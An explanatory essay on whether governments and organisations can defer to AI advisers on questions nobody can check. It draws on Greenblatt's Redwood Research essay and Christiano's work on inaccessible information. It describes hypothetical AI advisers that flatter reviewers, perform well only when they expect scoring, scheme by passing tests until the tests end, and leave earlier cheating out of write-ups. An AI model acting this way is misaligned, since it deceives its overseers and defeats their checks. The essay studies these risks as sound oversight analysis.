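But checkable questions may show the adviser at its best. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that AI systems are especially good at AI research and development. Companies are trying hard to make them good at it, and the work suits current training methods because it is fairly easy to verify. A developer that can mark answers reliably can also train on them, so the ministry's test questions are likely to come from the subjects where the adviser has had the most useful training.

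Suppose an adviser gets 90 per cent of questions right on subjects where it was trained on marked answers, and 65 per cent on subjects where it wasn't. A ministry that tests it only on subjects from its training will expect 90 per cent everywhere. The developer could measure the gap by leaving a few checkable subjects out of training and testing the adviser on them. The 65 per cent would be a better guide to the accuracy of unchecked advice, though perhaps still too high if the uncheckable questions are harder.

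AI systems also write well, although nobody can specify exactly what good writing is. Bowkis and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this than skill spreading beyond checkable tasks: readers can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train for it with human feedback. Developers can't train for good advice on deterrence this way if the people giving the feedback are poor judges of it.

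An adviser may also mean well but lack a particular skill. One critic of plans to hand safety research over to AI imagines a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy. If the musician makes terrible decisions, that doesn't show that the kindness was fake.

### Three advisers with the same record

The third premise, about aims, is harder to test. Suppose three advisers gave identical answers to 1,000 checkable questions, and each got 800 right.

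The honest adviser works out what is most likely to be true and reports it, whatever the question. The pleaser gives the answer it expects reviewers to approve. The reviewers had the correct answers to these 1,000 questions, so the pleaser had to be accurate to win their approval. The test-taker is accurate only when it expects someone to score its answer. Otherwise it makes little effort or pursues its own aim.

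The ministry has hired one of the three and doesn't know which. Suppose it initially gives the honest adviser a 50 per cent chance, the pleaser 30 per cent and the test-taker 20 per cent. All three were equally likely to produce the record, so reading it should leave those probabilities unchanged. Another 10,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

Now suppose that on unchecked decisions the honest adviser gives good advice 80 per cent of the time, the pleaser 50 per cent and the test-taker 40 per cent. The chance that the ministry's next piece of unchecked advice is good is

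(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 63 per cent.

The ministry would therefore be wrong to expect 80 per cent just because the adviser got 80 per cent of the checkable questions right.

To tell the honest adviser from the pleaser, the ministry needs questions that its reviewers get wrong and someone else has answered correctly. For example, officials might firmly believe that two-week courses raise earnings, when an unpublished trial has found that they don't. The ministry could give the adviser the older evidence without the trial and ask whether the courses raise earnings. An honest and able adviser would be more likely to doubt that they do, while a pleaser would agree with the officials.

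The test-taker might pass that test if it suspected that someone had the answer. To expose it, the ministry needs questions that it will score but that look like ordinary work. Suppose the test-taker is right only half the time on questions it doesn't expect anyone to score, compared with 80 per cent for the honest adviser. If the adviser gets 16 out of 20 such questions right, the odds that it is honest and not a test-taker rise by a factor of

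(0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴ ≈ 47.

The ministry would then learn more about the adviser's aims from twenty disguised questions than from 10,000 obvious ones, provided the disguise works. If the test-taker recognises half of the disguised questions and answers those as well as the honest adviser would, its success rate rises to 65 per cent and the factor falls from 47 to about 3.

The remaining option is to look for evidence of why the adviser answered as it did. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says inner alignment aims to ensure that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can be confident about situations they can't check. It argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, sometimes with another model's help when the transcripts are long. Such a review might catch a test-taker whose written reasoning mentions the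 scoring. It is less likely to catch a pleaser that has learned its reviewers' preferences without spelling them out, and even with a model's help, it would not show whether an honest recommendation was correct.

### Inaccessible information

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has explained why training might produce a pleaser even if the system has the knowledge people want from it. In his example, people train a model to predict what a woman called Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but if people ask it what she is thinking, they can't check its answer.

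Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it, even once during training, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would supply it too. Other facts are inaccessible. For example, people can find out how senators vote but may be unable to find out what private agreements lay behind the votes. It is also easier to find out whether an argument convinces people than whether it is correct.

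Long-range forecasts are a borderline case. A model that learned to forecast the next day by accurately simulating the world could run the same simulation for a year, but one that learned only short-term patterns couldn't. Christiano considers this sort of transfer "dicey" and doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

Developers could try to train the model to report what it has worked out about Alice's thoughts by rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with what she says. The model could earn that reward by putting what it has worked out into words, or by predicting which answer will satisfy the person marking it. The second way might be easier to learn because the model can already predict what people, including markers, will say and do, while the first requires something extra.

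Adding more checks may not help if the model can predict which answers will pass them. Such a model may even score better than an honest one, because the person marking sometimes judges true answers to be wrong.

This argument doesn't prove that training will produce pleasers. A model that works out the truth and then decides what to say does more computation than one that simply reports the truth. Training that rewards using less computation might therefore favour honesty, if honest answers earn the best score. Researchers might also learn enough about a model's internal computations to tell which of the two it is doing. Christiano presents the argument as informal and thinks it may have gaps. The argument still gives the government a reason to doubt that an adviser will share its best guess about a rival's intentions just because it has one.

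### Why a proxy task is hard to validate

A proxy task is a checkable task that developers use to train or test an ability needed for an uncheckable one. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research. The real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two seem closely related, because a system that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the system may only have learned to predict their results.

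The only direct way to measure whether skill at the proxy carries over to the real task is to score the system on the real task. Researchers who could do that reliably would have much less need for the proxy.

The foundation would have the same problem if it chose its adviser by how well it predicts which papers other researchers will cite. It could score those predictions after a few years. But to learn whether good predictors of citations also choose good research programmes, it would need a set of programmes whose value it already knew.

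Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of how AI systems generalise that is good enough to predict when a skill will carry over. Or they could get better at judging work on the real task, for example by splitting the task into smaller questions. Some of these will still require judgement, but the method is useful if they are easier to judge than the original task.

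Researchers can practise on tasks that are hard for most people but easy for specialists. The foundation could have its general staff train an adviser on questions about funding chemistry, using only their own judgement, and then ask chemists to mark the results. If the chemists rated the adviser's answers above the staff's, the adviser would have outperformed the people who trained it. That would be encouraging evidence that skill carries over to questions chemists can judge, but the foundation would still have to assume that it carries over to questions nobody can judge.

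### Greenblatt's four tests

Greenblatt proposes ways to gather this sort of evidence in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). To defer, here, is to act on an adviser's judgement without being able to check it. He is mainly concerned with AI developers who hand over nearly all their safety work to AI systems, including decisions about strategy, perhaps in a hurry. He mostly assumes that other work has ruled out scheming, tampering with the training data, and systems that behave differently because they have noticed a test. Of the three advisers, he sets aside the test-taker and asks how to recognise one that is both able and honest.

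One test is to have the AI system work in a different field where experts can judge the results. Physicists have studied string theory extensively, for example, so they could judge whether a system makes sensible progress from an early stage of the subject. The developer would have to keep later discoveries out of the training data, perhaps by using only old texts. Greenblatt thinks such tests would be the most thorough but could be hard to set up. He also expects the system's aims to affect its success in such a field somewhat less than they affect its strategic decisions.

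Another test is whether the system can reproduce unpublished research, whose results it can't have read. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, both have unpublished work that may resemble the research that is hardest to check. But the people marking the system's answers may share the original researchers' mistakes, so reproducing a finding doesn't show that it is right.

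In Greenblatt's third test, the developer gives very large resources to a system it has never trained to forecast, and asks for the best forecasts the system can make. Ideally, the system would work out how to train a copy of itself to forecast, compare several approaches and decide how much to trust each. The developer could then check the forecasts against later events. This would be better evidence for the ministry than an ordinary forecasting score, because it would show whether the system uses its abilities well on a task it hasn't practised. Once developers train systems directly on forecasting, they lose most of that evidence.

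In the fourth test, developers weaken the supervision that a system receives in training and measure how much worse the system performs. Suppose a developer trains four versions of an adviser. One gets feedback on tasks that take an expert up to eight hours to check, and the other three get feedback only on tasks that take less time to check. The developer then gives all four versions tasks that take 16 hours to check and pays experts to check the work properly. The table shows two possible results.

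| Longest task checked in training | Good answers, method A | Good answers, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 79% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 50% |

Method B loses ten percentage points each time the supervision halves, but a developer that tested only the best-supervised versions would think the two training methods equally good. Suppose the foundation's question would take 1,024 hours to check, 128 times as long as the longest task in training. If the trend continued, method B would give good answers only 20 per cent of the time, while method A would do so about 76 per cent of the time.

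Greenblatt would ideally like a graph like this to cover task difficulty, task length and quality of supervision, but he doesn't expect real results to be so tidy. The trend might also change between 16 and 1,024 hours, where nobody can check. Method A's results would still be a better reason for trust than a high score alone, because they suggest the system's performance doesn't depend much on how closely people supervised it.

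### How much these tests could show

Greenblatt thinks developers could get a decent amount of useful evidence from such tests, but he doesn't expect high assurance. He expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

Long projects are hard to test because somebody has to check the results. Suppose an AI system will work alone for five months at 50 times human speed. The developer could first run a one-month trial, which would produce about four years' worth of human work. The real project would be only five times longer, so Greenblatt isn't very worried about the difference in length. But if the work involves philosophical or strategic judgement, experts might need years to decide whether the trial had gone well.

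Greenblatt also suggests a temporary solution for strategy. If developers can test everything except whether a system makes good strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions while AI systems do the rest of the work. Later systems might be good enough to take over the decisions too. He expects this arrangement to slow developers down relative to their competitors, so he doesn't think it could last indefinitely.

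Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on his assumption about scheming, because a schemer could pass all four tests by behaving well until they were over. He discusses tests that tempt a system to cheat, and even building an entire fake world around it, but he says that tests of behaviour are unlikely to withstand a system that is deliberately trying to defeat them. If researchers train a system until signs of scheming disappear, they may not know whether they have removed the scheming or taught the system to hide it.

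### Critics and replies

Some critics doubt that any training process can produce advice better than the judgement of the people running it. One critic imagines an organisation that holds an essay competition to find out what it is getting wrong about AI. The judges always give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than they thought, so an AI system trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them.

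Supporters of handing work over to AI reply that developers can reward good reasoning instead of agreeable conclusions, for example by checking whether a system changes its mind sensibly when it gets new evidence. They also suggest going in small steps, so that a system that can do three months of an expert's work would help to build and test one that can do six months, and so on. Each system would then have to judge only a slightly more capable successor.

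Going from three months' worth of work to 32 years' worth takes seven doublings. If each doubling had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious error and nobody corrected any, all seven would succeed about 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷). Supporters hope that each system would repair small errors so that they wouldn't build up, but nobody knows whether that would happen. Critics add that many short pieces of work can't always replace one long piece, because each worker can pass on only part of what it has understood.

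The reply about good reasoning is partly convincing. Officials who wrongly believe in two-week courses may still recognise that an adviser has ignored half the evidence. But people also disagree about how much weight evidence deserves, and disputes about strategy are often entirely about this.

Another objection is that experts on AI safety disagree strongly, so even an AI system with an expert's judgement might be wrong. Greenblatt names four well-known researchers who disagree widely and thinks any of them would probably have good enough judgement. In his view, poor judgement within that range would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work five times slower, and AI systems could try several approaches at once. He also points out that human researchers would face the same problem without AI.

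One commenter replied that experts don't combine approaches like this, since each acts on their own opinion. Greenblatt called this a fair point and said he would think about it more. Combining approaches works better for research than for the government's crisis, because researchers can pursue several theories in parallel, but the government has to either make the threat or not.

### Trust in human experts

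People often follow human experts without being able to check their advice, but they usually have reasons to trust those experts besides their record. It may therefore be fair to demand more of an AI system.

A human expert shares some of the motives of the government they advise. A general who recommends threatening another country lives in the country that would suffer if the threat led to war, and probably has family there. An AI adviser has no such stake. Its developer may have trained it to care about people's safety, or to act as if it does, but whether the training worked is part of what the government is trying to find out.

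Another basis for trust is long acquaintance, both with the particular expert and with people in general. Employers can learn a lot from watching someone work because they know roughly how human abilities and habits go together. Greenblatt warns that people have much less experience of how abilities and habits vary among AI systems, and that developers may change them by more than they ever vary among humans.

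The government can test an AI adviser in ways it can't test a general. It can put one system through thousands of invented situations, record every answer, and repeat a situation with a single detail changed. Such testing could partly make up for not having worked with the system for long, at least until the developer replaces it.

Liability carries over least well from human advisers to AI systems. A human adviser who gives reckless or dishonest advice may lose a job, a reputation or a licence, and in some cases face a court. An AI system has no career to protect, and the threat of being switched off deters it only if it cares about that. The government could make the developer pay for bad advice, which would give the company a reason to test its system more carefully. This would help with faults the company can find, but no payment could make up for a war, and liability would do less to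 prevent strategic mistakes that nobody can prove.

None of this makes human experts reliable on strategy. A general, for example, may want a war because it could bring promotion. But if an AI adviser and a human expert have the same record, we start with less additional evidence about the AI's aims. The AI may still deserve more trust in some cases, because its record can be much longer and it can be tested more thoroughly.

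### Following some of the advice

The government can rely on its AI adviser for some tasks and keep control of others. Greenblatt describes this kind of partial deference and expects it to matter well before anyone defers to AI on everything.

How good the advice has to be depends on what is at stake. Let G be the gain from following good advice and L the loss from following bad advice, both compared with what officials would otherwise have done. On average, following the advice is worthwhile if the chance that it is good is greater than

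L / (G + L).

For a small research grant, the gain and the loss might be about equal, so the foundation could follow advice that is more likely than not to be good. The 63 per cent from the example of the three advisers would be enough. For the government, the harm from wrongly making a threat might be nine times the gain from rightly making one, which puts the threshold at 90 per cent. Even if tests proved that the adviser was honest, its 80 per cent wouldn't be enough.

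The table suggests how far each of the three could reasonably rely on an adviser with a good record on checkable work.

| Who is asking | What it could leave largely to the adviser | What people should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry | Forecasts of enrolment and unemployment; which subsidy designs to try out | What the subsidy is for, and which design to keep after a trial |
| The foundation | Methods and experiments within a programme that has agreed tests | Which programmes to fund, and how to divide the money |
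| The government | Forecasts of troop movements over the next few months; a first list of options | Whether to make the threat |

People can score the items in the middle column later or easily correct them. The ministry can safely try a design it doesn't fully trust, because it will compare the results with those of another design and can stop using it.

A foundation that took AI advice only on measurable questions would need its staff to keep thinking about the unmeasurable ones themselves. If they neglected those questions, the foundation could make the same mistake as a company Christiano imagines, which bases every decision on quick experiments and easily measured results. The company's software would become impossible to maintain, and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because its measurements would capture neither problem. If rivals made decisions faster by handing them to AI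 systems, the foundation would face growing pressure to do the same.

People can also lose control of a decision while still formally making it. If an AI adviser writes the list of options, the forecasts and the summary of the evidence, a minister may do little more than approve the adviser's choice. Asking another AI system to continue or review the work may not be enough. Greenblatt's April essay for Redwood Research reports that AI systems often fail to mention earlier cheating when they do further work on the same project, probably in part because misleading write-ups have convinced them.

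The number of decisions matters too. An official who has to approve 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If the adviser handled 95 routine ones and someone checked a random sample afterwards, the official would have more than an hour and a half for each of the other five.
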